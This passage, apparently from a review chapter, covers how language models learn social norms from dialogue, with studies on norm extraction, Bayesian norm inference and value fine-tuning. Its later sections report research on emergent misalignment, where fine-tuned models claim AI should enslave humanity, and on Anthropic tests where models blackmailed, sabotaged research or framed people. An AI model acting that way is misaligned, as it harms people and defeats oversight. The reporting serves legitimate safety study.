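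Finally, language models filled in the structure for each conversation and checked the results. In the stricter version, several copies of a model drew up criteria, scored each description against them and decided whether to keep it. Three students judged a sample of 726 descriptions. With checking, the share of descriptions relevant to their conversation rose from 81% to 88.4%, and the match between descriptions and concepts improved from 91% to 94.8%.

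The models were much worse at judging whether anyone had violated the norm. On this yes-or-no question, they were right 60.3% of the time before the check and 66.1% after it. The students agreed with each other fairly well, so the answers were not just a matter of taste. It seems to be much easier for a model to name a norm that fits a conversation than to tell whether the people in it followed that norm, and the second skill matters more for learning from what people correct and let pass.

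Pujari and Goldwasser also found that adding the descriptions to the input of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, raised its F1 for recognising emotions in Chinese television dialogue from 24.7 to 29.8. The added text also covered the setting and the speakers' relationships, so the norms may account for only part of the gain. The project covers one language, and its creators warn that the models may have brought Western assumptions into descriptions of Chinese life.

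### Learning from rules that people state

Speakers sometimes state a rule outright, so nobody needs to infer it. Olson and Forbus built their program for such cases. It turns a sentence like "You should not eat on the bus" into a frame with four slots: context, behaviour, evaluation and prevalence. Words such as "should" and "may" fill the evaluation slot with "obligatory", "optional" or "impermissible", while "often" and "rarely" fill the prevalence slot. The same frame can therefore record both "People sometimes steal" and "You should not steal" without conflict, which a NormSage list could not guarantee.

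The program also calculates a degree of belief in each norm. Each statement puts a weight of 0.9 on what it asserts and leaves 0.1 uncommitted. If two people forbid eating on the bus, the belief that it is impermissible rises to 1 − 0.1² = 0.99. If one forbids it and another says it is optional, the program multiplies the weights, discards the contradictory combination and rescales the rest. Each view then gets 0.09/0.19, or about 0.47, and the program accepts neither. This is a sensible way to represent a real disagreement, but the method also gives the bus driver's word no more weight than a passing stranger's, which is less sensible.

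Olson and Forbus tested the program on 100 sentences that state norms and 135 that do not. Some of the 135 were deliberately similar to norms. For example, "Karli yelled in the library" has the same behaviour and setting as "You should not yell in the library" but states no rule. The program recognised all 100 norms and misclassified only four of the other sentences as norms, for an F1 of 0.98. It also answered all 94 questions about what it had learned correctly. These scores are far higher than NormMark's because the task is far easier. Olson and Forbus wrote or simplified the sentences themselves, and the questions were about those same sentences.

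People rarely state norms this explicitly in real conversation. The program's patterns would probably miss "Could you take that outside?" because it contains no "should". They would work well on written rules, such as a sign on the reading-room door. A practical system could combine the two methods by having a language model rewrite hints and complaints as explicit statements and a program like this one weigh those statements against each other.

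### Is the model finding norms or reciting them?

GPT-3 was trained on a great deal of text about libraries, bosses and ageing parents before it was given any transcripts. It could have matched a transcript's setting to a norm it had already learned, and the raters would still have found that norm correct and relevant. Some evidence suggests that this happened. Only about 1,250 of NormSage's 20,500 norms were specific to a culture, and a rule such as letting others speak suits almost any argument. In Pujari and Goldwasser's sample, nearly one in five of the unchecked descriptions had little relevance to the conversation they were supposed to be based on.

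A system can reasonably use prior knowledge when it extracts norms from a recording. A person visiting a new library also arrives with expectations, and uses a stranger's remark to confirm that the usual rule holds there. But if the system would give the same answer without the recording, it would miss norms that are local, new or surprising.

A simple control would show whether the model's rule depends on the recording. Researchers could first give the model the setting without the conversation and see whether it writes the same rule. They could then give it an altered conversation, in which the phone's owner gets up to leave and another reader says, "No need, everyone takes calls in here." A model that uses the transcript should now write the opposite rule instead of reciting the usual ban on phones. Fung and colleagues and Pujari and Goldwasser relied instead on human judgements of the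 finished rules, which can't show whether the rules came from the transcripts.

Three studies from 2026 ran versions of this control, although two of them tested how models behave in conversation rather than what rules they write. Jacniacki and Bilski (2026), in *SCENE*, placed six models in simulated group chats with pairs of opposite norms. On average, the models complied 99.3% of the time when the group used informal address, but 64.3% when it used formal address. They also followed a group's preference for long answers better than a preference for short ones. A model that took its norms only from the chat should have done about equally well on both norms in each pair.

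In *LoSoNA*, Winiarek, Bilski and Jacniacki (2026) tested whether models follow a norm that a group shows only by example, such as answering bad news with a practical next step and no sympathy. The model had to write the next message in each scene. They first gave each scene's last message to a Gemini model without the examples, and dropped the scene if the reply already followed the norm. On the remaining 38 scenes, eight models followed the norm 33.2% of the time on average. A hint that the chat might contain a relevant norm raised the average to 46.1%. Given the hint, Gemini 3.1 Pro followed the norm 84.2% of the time, and Claude Fable 5 did so 81.6% of the time. The best models can evidently infer an unstated norm from a transcript, but they often don't do so without a hint. Gemini's narrow lead is hard to interpret because a Gemini model also judged the answers.

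The strictest version uses norms that no model is likely to have encountered. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) used 48 made-up, arbitrary rules for groups of AI agents debating exam questions, such as starting every message with the nonsense word "gramblix" or including a star. The agents shared their reasoning only with a newcomer who followed the rule. One of the newcomer's aids worked much like NormSage. A language model read past debates, wrote down the rule it inferred in a sentence or two, and edited the newcomer's messages to fit it. The edited messages followed the true rule 63.3% of the time when the aid ran on Gemma 4 31B, but only 11.9% with GPT-5 Nano and 5.9% with Qwen3 8B.

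The written rules can mix a group's norm with recitation of what a model would say about good answers in general. One group's only requirement was to include the phrase "As an AI language model", but the aid put that phrase at the end of a long demand for clear, structured and precise reasoning. Uptake also differed between nonsense words. With another aid, which copied from examples, Qwen3 8B opened messages with "gramblix" 62% of the time when the group required it, but with "zorbax" only 1.6% of the time when that was the required word. Wynn and colleagues suggest that models may pick up patterns that fit what they already write easily, whether or not the group enforces them.

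A weakness of these experiments is that a rule about stars has no purpose or connection to a setting. A model that fails to learn it might still do well with a rule about phones in libraries, where background knowledge legitimately helps. Nobody seems to have tried the reversed-transcript test on written rules from real human recordings, although it would require few resources.

Most other recent work addresses related tasks. In *MINDS*, Sahu, Som and colleagues (2025) point out that earlier annotated collections mostly used isolated utterances or synthetic dialogue, and they offer a cross-cultural corpus for classifying norms and detecting whether speakers follow them. *Cultural Compass* (2026) describes a two-step check on AI assistants, in which a model picks the relevant norms from a list, then judges whether the assistant's reply breaks them or encourages the user to do so. *NormGenesis*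 (2025) generates dialogues from norms. All of this is useful for detection, but it starts from norms that are already known. So even the best models only sometimes discover unfamiliar norms, and smaller ones mostly fail.

### What a written rule gains and loses

The main advantage of a written rule is that people can correct it. A librarian who saw "It is rude to talk on the phone in public" on a list could change "in public" to "in the reading room" in a few seconds, whereas the same mistake in a model's weights would be hard to find and would take further training to remove. Olson and Forbus's program stores the sentence behind each belief, so someone could trace a bad rule to the person who taught it. Written rules also let people see what a system has concluded about their norms. This matters because, as Fung and colleagues acknowledge, some of the norms may be stereotypes, and readers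 may give a machine's list more authority than it deserves.

A one-sentence rule usually gives the action and the context but not how strongly people demand compliance. It also can't list every exception, such as the urgent call from the hospital, because the list would be too long for anyone to check. Whoever applies the rule has to supply the missing judgement, and Pujari and Goldwasser's 66% on violations suggests that models can't yet do this reliably.

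Writing a rule down first can even make an aid less likely to follow the norm. In Wynn and colleagues' experiment, an aid that edited each new message to resemble past ones, without stating a rule, followed the group's norm 61.4% of the time on average, compared with about 27% for the aid that wrote a rule first. When the written rule was wrong, every message edited to fit it was likely to be wrong too. Gemma's much better result suggests that this is less of a problem for stronger models, but the two weaker models did better working from the examples than from their own summaries of them.

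## Training a model to imitate recorded dialogue

In Wynn and colleagues' experiment, the models that copied a group's past messages had those messages only in their context. A developer can instead train a model on the conversations, adjusting its weights until it continues them well. This is imitation learning, which means training a system to reproduce recorded behaviour, in this case the next words of a conversation.

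### What the loss counts

The transcript of the reading-room exchange has eleven words: "Hello, yes, I can talk", "Could you take that outside?" and "Sorry". The next-word loss adds up −log p for every word, where p is the probability the model gave that word, so the breach, the rebuke and the apology all contribute to the total. If training raises the probability of one word from 0.1 to 0.5, that word's term falls from 2.30 to 0.69 (using natural logarithms), whether the word is "talk", "outside" or "sorry". The apology is the best evidence that the phone's owner accepts the norm, but it contributes only one term to the loss, while the other turns contribute five each.

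Over many recordings, the loss also determines what probability the model should give each kind of conduct. Suppose a phone rings in each of 100 recordings of reading rooms, and 30 owners answer at their desks while 70 go outside first. If the model gives probability p to answering at the desk, its loss on these choices is −30 log p − 70 log(1 − p), which is lowest at p = 0.3. A perfect imitator playing the phone's owner would therefore answer at the desk 30% of the time. Its conduct would match the descriptive norm, and the injunctive norm would appear only in its predictions of what the other readers say next.

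Fine-tuning can restrict the loss to one speaker's words. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, write the usual objective as −E[log π(y*(x) | x)], where x is the conversation so far, y*(x) is the reply to copy, π is the probability the model gives that reply, and E is the average over conversations. If x ends with the stranger's request and y* is "Sorry, I'll go outside", the model learns to apologise but isn't trained to predict the request. If each conversation has only one target reply, the loss is lowest when the model gives that reply a probability of one. The recording doesn't show whose conduct deserves copying, so the developer decides this by choosing y*.

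### From many speakers to one character

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) compares a pre-trained model to an author who has to understand every character in a story. In one example, a model continues a story about Linda, who asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. David gives her a lukewarm reference. To write this, the model has to represent both David's motives and what Linda could expect of him.

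A prompt can select one of these characters. Developers have turned a pre-trained model into a rudimentary assistant by showing it fourteen sample conversations in which an "Assistant" behaves helpfully, then having it write the Assistant's next reply. Later training (post-training) makes the selection last. According to Marks and colleagues, each training example is evidence about what sort of character would give that reply, and training makes the Assistant more like that sort of character.

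This account suggests a difficulty with learning norms from replies alone. "Sorry, I'll go outside" fits a considerate person, but also a timid one who would apologise for anything. Training a model to copy the reply strengthens both characters, and only other examples can distinguish them, such as one in which the phone's owner politely refuses an unreasonable demand. The account comes from Anthropic, which is less confident that it fully explains how assistants behave, or that it will still hold for models with longer and more intensive post-training.

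### What models know about everyday norms

Predicting many speakers well requires some knowledge of what they find acceptable, and by 2025 models had a great deal of it. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) compared four models with 555 Americans on 555 everyday scenarios. The scenarios paired each of 37 behaviours, such as whistling, crying or talking on the phone, with each of 15 situations, such as a church, a bus or a job interview. Each participant rated 50 scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate), and each scenario received about 40 ratings. The researchers asked each model five times to estimate the average rating American respondents would give, then averaged its answers.

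GPT-4.5's estimates accounted for 89% of the variation in average ratings between scenarios, compared with 91% for GPT-5 and 82% for Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers also measured how far each model's estimates and each person's ratings typically were from the group's average.

| Model | Average error (points) | People outperformed | People outperformed, with estimates rounded to whole numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
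| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 100% | 99.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 99.5% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 99.1% | 97.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 98.0% | 96.0% |

People could answer only in whole numbers, so the last column is the fairer comparison. It still favours the models, which estimated the group's average while the people gave their own opinions. Someone who hates whistling on buses would count as inaccurate even if they knew most passengers don't mind it. Strimling and colleagues reply that people rating appropriateness are mostly reporting a shared standard. A follow-up, *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms*, removed this difference by asking 320 people to estimate the averages. Six models still clearly outperformed the average person, partly because people often gave extreme right-or-wrong answers even when estimating an average.

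The models also made similar mistakes. In Strimling and colleagues' data, the correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.29 to 0.60. GPT-4.5 estimated 2.73 for reading in church, but people gave it 6.43, probably because they pictured a hymn book or a Bible. It estimated 1.27 for mumbling at the cinema, but people gave it 4.00 and may have recognised that mumbling is the most considerate way to talk during a film. All four models overrated kissing at the cinema, an error that Strimling and colleagues suggest may come from films and novels. The follow-up found that averaging several models barely helped, because their errors overlap, whereas averaging people's estimates helped a great deal. Combining people with models worked best. A developer who used several models to check each other's norms would therefore miss many of the mistakes they share.

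These results show that models learn a lot about norms from text, but they can't show how much comes from imitating dialogue. The training text also includes etiquette advice, novels and research papers, and the study's design follows one published in 1974. All four models had also been through post-training. The ratings cover only one country, and *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* traced differences between societies partly to how much each prioritises moral concerns such as care.

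Predicting the average rating is also easier than using a norm in a particular situation. *Where Norms and References Collide* (Abrams, Eskandari Miandoab and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can use norms to work out which object a speaker means during everyday tasks such as cleaning, tidying and serving. Even the strongest models tested struggled to do this consistently, especially when a norm was implicit or conflicted with another. Different tests are needed to establish whether accurate prediction amounts to understanding.

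### Training for a chosen value

Imitation alone doesn't determine which character a model takes on, so developers fine-tune models on examples of the values they want. Many use preference pairs, two replies to the same message with one marked as better. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then raises the probability of the better reply relative to the worse one.

In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) used DPO to train eight versions of three open models for 15 values, one value at a time. The values included empathy, honesty, fairness, privacy, humour and creativity, along with deception and violence for comparison. They had a language model label the values in four existing collections of preference pairs. For each value, they kept the pairs in which only one reply expressed it and marked that reply as the preferred one, reversing the original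 preference where necessary.

They then gave the models 6,360 writing requests on political topics and counted how often the replies expressed the chosen value. Training alone had little effect on models that had already been through post-training. For Mistral's assistant model, the average share of replies expressing the value rose from 2.8% to 4.5% with training alone, to 42.9% with only an instruction in the prompt, and to 48.8% with both. For Llama's pre-trained version, the instruction alone had no effect, but the share rose from 1.4% to 8.8% with training and to 27.4% with both. So training on a few thousand examples can make a model express a value more often without making it do so in most replies, and much of what looks like a trained value may depend on the prompt.

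Training for one value also changed others. Models trained for creativity also expressed innovation, those trained for honesty expressed respect and transparency, and those trained for justice expressed fairness. When Arora and colleagues trained assistant models for deception, the replies mostly expressed transparency and accountability, which suggests that earlier safety training outweighed the new training. The number of training examples didn't predict success. Justice appeared in about half of the replies after training on 3,590 pairs, but curiosity in only 14% after 15,758. Requests about political issues invite talk of justice, so the test may explain part of this gap.

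The side effects were harder to guess from the names of the values. Every value made the models more likely to express empathy and validate what users said, and the humour models sometimes claimed to have a physical body. Models trained for honesty, empathy or legality refused more harmful requests. Models trained for creativity refused fewer than the original models did, and fewer than models trained for deception or violence. Scores on general knowledge and arithmetic barely changed, so a developer who checked only these would have missed the changes in behaviour. Arora and colleagues measured the side effects with both the training and the prompt in place, so the training may account for only part of them.

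In a larger study, *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) tried to predict which values would change together. They took 66 values from Anthropic's document describing Claude's intended character. They trained copies of four open models, each copy on a single value, then tested each copy on 11,188 scenarios in which two values supported different actions.

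Let a be how strongly a model's actions favour some other value before training, on a scale from 0 to 1, and a′ the same score afterwards. The study measures the spillover as

G = (a′ − a)/(1 − a) if a′ ≥ a, and G = (a′ − a)/a otherwise.

For example, if training for honesty raised a model's fairness score from 0.6 to 0.8, G would be 0.2/0.4 = 0.5, meaning that training had closed half of the gap to a perfect score of 1. A negative G means that training for one value weakened another.

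Liu and colleagues then checked whether similar descriptions of two values predicted a high G. They barely did, with a rank correlation of 0.05, where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical rankings. When the researchers instead compared the model's internal activity as it applied each value in context, the correlation rose to 0.45, out of a possible 0.89 or so. A developer who writes "consideration for others" into a list of values therefore can't tell from the wording what else training on it will change. The internal measurements help, but they leave much of the spillover unexplained.

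### What one-sided training takes away

Training for one side of a disagreement can also damage a model's grasp of the other side. Dierking and colleagues tested this with everyday decisions that people from different cultures might reasonably make differently, such as whether to put individual autonomy or the group first. Their questions covered six such dimensions, each with two opposing sides. They trained separate copies of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 towards each side, and left all questions about work and family out of the training to see whether the effects would spread to new topics.

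Very early in training, the models began choosing the trained side on nearly all the test questions, including those about work and family. Dierking and colleagues call this default collapse. A strong default need not be a problem if the model can still take the other side when a user or setting calls for it. But as training continued, the models also lost this ability, which the researchers call steerability. They increasingly gave the trained answer even when explicitly told to answer from the opposing perspective. Steerability also declined, though later, when models wrote freely instead of choosing between two options.

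The formula behind a common training method shows how a small preference can become a near-certainty. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a program learns from people's preferences to score replies, and training then raises the average score while penalising the model for moving away from its starting point. The best solution is

π*(y | x) ∝ π_base(y | x) · exp(β r(x, y)),

where π_base is the starting model, r is the score, and a larger β means a weaker penalty. If replies on one side of a question score at least Δ higher than those on the other, training multiplies the odds in their favour by at least exp(βΔ). Take a model that starts out evenly split on whether a junior clerk may call the boss "David", with a gap Δ of only 0.1 because the raters were nearly evenly split too. With β = 10, the model would say yes about 73% of the time, and with β = 50, more than 99% of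 the time.

Dierking and colleagues also asked why the models stopped following instructions to take the other side. Mostly, the models could no longer recognise which answer the other side would give, rather than recognising it but not giving it. The researchers therefore gave the final Llama models, whose steerability was close to zero, a little extra training on matching answers to perspectives. Recognition and steerability both rose above 90% on new questions, and the models largely kept their trained default. Some of the recovery may be due to the similar wording of the two tasks.

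These experiments pushed models in one direction much harder than ordinary post-training does, since ordinary post-training mixes many goals. They are still relevant to recorded dialogue, because a collection from one country's offices is one-sided in the same way. One-sided fine-tuning does not reward a model for keeping track of which community a norm belongs to. After enough training on American office talk, a model might be unable to identify the greeting a more formal office expects, even though it had learned this in pre-training.

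### How a narrow lesson spreads

Training on a narrow set of bad examples can change a model's overall character. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks …*, fine-tuned models to write computer code with security flaws, and the models then behaved badly on subjects unrelated to code. According to Nature Asia's Japanese-language summary (2026), a fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a set of unrelated questions, including that AI should enslave humanity, while the original model gave none. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

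The implications of the examples seem to matter more than their content. In Betley's earlier *Emergent Misalignment*, the broad change disappeared when the training data gave the flawed code an innocent purpose, such as a lesson on security. Marks and colleagues explain this by what the code implies about the character of the person writing it. Someone who secretly puts flaws in a stranger's program is probably malicious or careless, whereas someone who writes flawed code for a class on request is just being helpful.

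Some experiments support this explanation. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identified a pattern of internal activity that existed before fine-tuning and was common to four unrelated kinds of bad training data. Removing the pattern during fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, and adding it to a model with no such fine-tuning produced misalignment in up to 45.4% of cases. Spreading the same amount of bad data over more subjects made the broad misalignment worse.

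The effect may be less stable than these figures suggest. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples at first seemed to correct misaligned models almost immediately. The researchers later found that reply length explained much of this, and once they evened out the lengths, the models could again become misaligned, recover and relapse. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the cause as still contested, with rival explanations based on a hidden character, the intent implied by the data, and the training process.

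Good conduct can spread in a similar way. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments at OpenAI in which a model wrote its own replies and training reinforced those that showed traits such as honesty and caution. In one experiment, conversations about health made up 5% of the training data, and the rest was standard. The model outperformed one trained only on standard data on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. For instance, its score for not cheating on impossible coding tasks rose from 0.136 to 0.400.

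In a control experiment, the researchers reused a set of conversations covering many subjects but rewarded general helpfulness instead of the beneficial traits. Scores improved significantly on none of ten representative tests, compared with seven when training rewarded the traits. The improvement therefore depended on how the trainers judged the replies, not just on seeing these situations. In a recording, the nearest equivalent to the trainers' judgement is the other speakers' reaction, which next-word prediction treats as more text to predict.

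After the training, the model refused 2.7% of ordinary requests, up from 1.5%, though its answers improved on requests that neither version refused. The researchers also tried to corrupt the model by training it to give bad medical advice. Its score on a general test of misalignment fell by 0.08, compared with 0.36 for a model that had not been through reinforcement learning. The smaller drop is encouraging, but any long period of reinforcement learning might have produced it, regardless of which traits were rewarded.

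### Examples of conduct or reasons for it

A recording usually shows what people did and only sometimes why. "Could you take that outside?" gives no reason, though the speaker could easily add "People are trying to read." *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments at Anthropic that suggest leaving out the reasons matters a great deal.

Researchers tested models in invented situations where an AI agent could reach its goal by blackmail, by sabotaging research or by framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did one of these things in 22% of cases. Training it on about 10,000 similar situations in which the assistant behaved properly reduced the rate only to 15%. The researchers then generated new replies with extra instructions that encouraged the assistant to think about its ethics and values, and removed the instructions before training. The assistant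 also behaved well in these replies but more often explained its behaviour, and training on them reduced the rate to about 3%.

Explanations helped even when the training examples looked quite different from the tests. In another set of examples, the user faced the dilemma and Claude gave advice, such as on a copyright dispute. Training on 3 million tokens (word fragments) of this advice material produced the same test performance as training on about 85 million tokens of examples that closely resembled the tests. The model also did better on a broader assessment of its conduct. The quality of the advice mattered most. The rate of misconduct was about 1% when Claude rewrote each reply to fit its written principles, and 19% when the researchers left out that step.

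These results favour examples with reasons over examples alone, but they don't isolate the effect of the reasons. The extra instructions and the rewriting could also have changed the tone and care of the replies. A stricter experiment would keep each action and its wording the same and vary only whether a reason followed, and perhaps whether the reason was a good one. All the tests also came from one company and mostly concerned serious misconduct rather than everyday norms such as keeping quiet in a library.

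Asking a model to reason before it answers doesn't seem to have the same benefit. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) compared models' stated values with the values expressed in their replies. The gap was slightly larger with step-by-step reasoning (0.1785) than without it (0.1685). For example, models often endorsed benevolence, but their replies matched that endorsement hardly better than chance. Reasons may therefore help more as training data than when a model generates them before answering, but no experiment has compared the two directly.

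### Choosing what the model imitates

Developers might want to remove quarrels, lies and insults from raw recordings before training, but a filter that deletes rude conversations would also delete the rebukes that rudeness provokes. A model trained on the remaining recordings might, for example, see thousands of quiet reading rooms but very little evidence that anyone minds noise. Filtering also depends on a program that can recognise the right material. When people checked the labels in Arora and colleagues' study, they confirmed about 77% of them overall but only 38% of those for empathy, perhaps because empathy is so common in AI replies that the checkers no longer noticed it.

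It is probably better to keep the whole exchange and control what the model learns from it. A developer could train only on the turns of speakers whose conduct is worth copying and leave the breach in the context, so that the model learns what the apology is for. The developer could also label bad conduct as bad. Marks and colleagues describe a method called inoculation prompting, in which developers change the prompt in the training data so that it explicitly asks for the flawed code. The model still learns to write such code, but it doesn't become broadly misaligned. A note that the next speaker is about to be inconsiderate might work similarly for the person on the phone, though nobody seems to have tried this with recorded conversation.

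The speakers rarely give reasons, so adding explanations would mean having a language model write most of them, and it could easily supply a standard justification that the speakers don't share. A model can also learn to recite principles without applying them. Kutasov and colleagues checked for this in models trained on documents about Claude's principles, and found that those which recalled the documents better also tended to behave better. However, the models' answers about Claude's beliefs still differed from their answers about their own. The best data for local norms would probably be reasons given by community members themselves, in interviews or in the arguments that follow a complaint.

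Developers also have to decide how many characters a model should be able to play. Training it to play only one makes an assistant easier to test and more predictable, but too much of this training can remove perspectives that other users need. Keeping many characters available increases the risk that the model will adopt an unwanted one. In one of Kutasov and colleagues' tests, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, so its good conduct may have depended partly on the name.

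Dierking and colleagues propose a compromise in which developers set a target for how often each perspective should appear. Training maximises the score while keeping the model's mix of perspectives close to that target. In a small first test, this moved the mix closer to the target on one cultural dimension while the model was being trained towards one side of another. The method suits questions where a range of answers is useful, such as how to divide time between work and family. It is less useful to a clerk who wants to know whether to call the boss "David". The clerk needs their own office's rule, so the model has to identify where the clerk works and still be able to follow either norm.

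## Telling enforced norms from habits and personal tastes

Once a model has identified a setting, it still has to work out which common behaviours there follow norms. In recordings of a library reading room, most readers might wear headphones, sit near the windows, and step outside before answering a phone. Only stepping outside follows a norm, but a model trained to imitate the recordings would reproduce all three.

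How people react when someone departs from a behaviour is better evidence of a norm than how common the behaviour is, because a habit can be more common than a norm. In a library, for example, nobody looks up when a reader arrives without headphones, but someone may well object when a reader takes a call. A learner then has to decide how much weight to give each reaction, or the lack of one.

### How much a rebuke should count

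Bayes' rule gives a precise way to do this. Let N be the hypothesis that the library's users forbid phone calls in the reading room, and let E be something the learner observes. The learner's new belief in N is

P(N | E) = P(E | N) P(N) / [P(E | N) P(N) + P(E | not N) P(not N)].

Here P(N) is the prior, or how probable the learner thought the rule was before the observation. The other terms give how likely the observation would be with and without the rule.

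As an invented example, suppose the prior probability that readers forbid calls is 0.1. If they do, somebody objects to half of all calls. If they don't, an irritable reader still objects to one call in fifty. One rebuke then raises the probability to (0.5 × 0.1)/(0.5 × 0.1 + 0.02 × 0.9), or about 0.74.

Good conduct is much weaker evidence of a rule than a rebuke is. Suppose that people whose phones ring step outside before answering 95% of the time if there is a rule, and 60% of the time if there isn't, because many people prefer to talk in private. Seeing one person step outside raises the probability that there is a rule only from 0.1 to about 0.15, although seeing ten people do so raises it to about 0.92. With these numbers, one rebuke is about as strong evidence as seven people stepping outside.

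The strength of the evidence from the ten departures also depends heavily on the 60% figure. If thick walls block the phone signal, perhaps 90% of people would step outside without any rule, and the same ten departures would raise the belief only to about 0.16. Bad reception would not weaken the evidence from the rebuke in the same way, because it gives nobody a reason to complain about a call.

Silence can be informative too. Suppose a learner is 90% sure of the rule and then observes ten calls that nobody objects to. Each silence multiplies the odds by 0.5/0.98, or about 0.51, so after ten the learner's confidence falls to about 1%.

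A rebuke may also express one person's taste, so its probability when no rule exists is 0.02 rather than zero. If two readers independently object to two different calls, the belief that a rule exists rises to about 0.99. Two objections from the same irritable reader should count for little more than one.

The figure of 0.74 leaves out the evidence from the call itself, since people take fewer calls where others forbid them. With the numbers above, a person answers inside the room 5% of the time if there is a rule and 40% if there isn't. The call therefore lowers the probability of a rule from 0.1 to about 0.01, and the rebuke then raises it to about 0.26. A learner that counted objections but ignored the breaches that provoked them would become too confident that a rule exists.

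People's judgements change in the same way. Tan and Ong (2019), in *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, showed 200 Americans two illustrated stories. In one, a diner leaves a tray on the table of a restaurant that has a place for returning trays, and an onlooker either asks the diner to return it or says nothing. In the other, somebody drops crumpled paper in the street. In both stories, participants thought a norm was less likely to exist after they saw the breach, but raised their estimate if the onlooker objected.

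Tan and Ong's model separates norms from tastes by assuming that each person has a private desire but everyone in the setting shares the same norm. Casey's request to have the tray returned is evidence both that Casey wants this and that a norm exists, but only the norm would affect what other diners do. Tan and Ong built the model from some participants' estimates of how norms and desires influence actions. Its predictions correlated with the conclusions that other participants drew, with an average correlation of 0.94 across the two stories.

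A version of the model with norms but no desires did much worse, with correlations of 0.38 for the tray and 0.46 for the litter. A version with desires but no norms fell to 0.77 for the litter but matched the full model for the tray, so only the littering results are clear evidence that people need the idea of a norm to make these judgements. Many participants were also certain that the norms existed before they saw anyone act, so the experiment shows more about how people adjust familiar norms than about how they discover new ones.

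### A learner that only watches

The same approach can work without rebukes if the learner can recognise when people act against their own interests. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games* (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, 2024) tested this in a simulated orchard beside a river. The agents earn rewards by eating apples, which grow back more slowly when the river is dirty. Three experienced agents follow five norms. For example, a cleaner must clean the river once it is more than 30% polluted, and a farmer must pay the cleaner in apples. A newcomer watches them and considers 68 possible norms.

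For each possible norm, the newcomer's program calculates how valuable every action would be to an agent that followed it. It then assumes that the agent takes action a with probability proportional to exp(Q(a)), where Q(a) is that value. A hungry agent with no norm to follow would be unlikely to walk past ripe apples on someone else's land, so when an agent does this, the program becomes more confident that a norm forbids taking them. The newcomer learned most of the five norms within 300 steps even though nobody in the orchard punishes anybody, whereas programs that learn by trial and error from sanctions need millions of steps.

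The newcomer also learned many norms that didn't exist. By the end it had accepted 83% of the real norms on average, but only 32% of the norms it accepted were real. Watching for longer lowered the second figure, which was 47% a quarter of the way through, when the newcomer had found only 25% of the real norms. When the experienced agents followed just one norm, only 6% of the accepted norms were real at the end.

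Some of these errors are minor. A rule about cleaning the river at 40% pollution overlaps with the real one at 30%, and the program assessed each candidate as if it were the only norm, so a high probability for one did not lower the probability of the other. More seriously, the newcomer inferred that agents must not move when the river was more than 55% polluted, because regular cleaning kept the river from ever getting that polluted. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan call such rules "accidentally fulfilled prohibitions". A learner could similarly infer a ban on whistling from a thousand hours of recordings in which nobody whistles.

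The newcomer also failed to learn one real norm, that farmers must pay cleaners. Its belief in this norm reached only 0.4. A farmer had to run after the cleaner to hand over the apples and often didn't manage it, so the newcomer probably took the missed payments as evidence that there was no such norm.

The agents generally had difficulty learning norms for particular roles. When Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan gave them limited lifespans and replaced those that died with novices, the agents passed on a prohibition that applied to everyone with lifespans of 50 steps, but did not reliably pass on the role-specific obligations even with 600. This was partly because a novice had only one other agent in its role to watch. Recordings of an office with one junior clerk would pose the same problem for a model learning how junior clerks should greet the boss.

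### Rules without a reason

A learner can often recognise a rule by its purpose. Silence helps people read, so a library is likely to require it, whereas headphones help only their wearer, so wearing them is probably a personal choice. But people also enforce some norms that have no direct effect on anyone's welfare, including many dress codes and greeting rituals. Researchers call these "silly rules". Drawing on earlier work, Wynn and colleagues argue that such rules are common and help to keep a community's system of enforcement stable. Only other people's reactions distinguish a silly rule from a habit, so silly rules are a good test of whether a learner attends to those reactions.

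The 48 arbitrary rules that Wynn and colleagues gave to groups of debating AI agents, such as including a star in every message, are all of this kind. Each group had a newcomer, Google's small model Gemma 3 4B, and two other agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano. They discussed 50 difficult multiple-choice questions over several rounds each. When the newcomer's last message broke the rule, the others replied "No response." without hinting at what the offence was, as people often do when they withdraw from someone. The newcomer mostly watched the early debates, then gradually took part more.

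The newcomer didn't learn the rule from a record of its last ten debates. It answered fewer than 30% of the questions correctly and rarely followed the rule. Using Claude Sonnet, a far stronger model, as the newcomer didn't solve the problem.

Wynn and colleagues therefore tried four aids, which they call "normative modules". In each, a language model edits the newcomer's messages before the newcomer sends them. With Infer + Edit, the model writes down a rule first, while with Direct Edit it works straight from past messages. With Contrastive, it also checks the newcomer's failed messages for a difference that explains the refusals. With Theory of Mind, it keeps notes on what each established agent seems to think the rule is and how strongly that agent enforces it.

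The results depended heavily on which model ran the aid, and also on the type of rule. The edited messages followed the rule 68.5% of the time on average with Gemma 4 31B, compared with about 35% with GPT-5 Nano or Qwen3 8B. Models followed rules that needed one local change, such as adding a symbol, 61% of the time, compared with 17% for rules that required an exact count, such as using the word "true" exactly twice. Some of these failures are probably errors in applying the rule, since a model can identify the rule correctly and still use the word three times.

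### Copying the habits along with the rule

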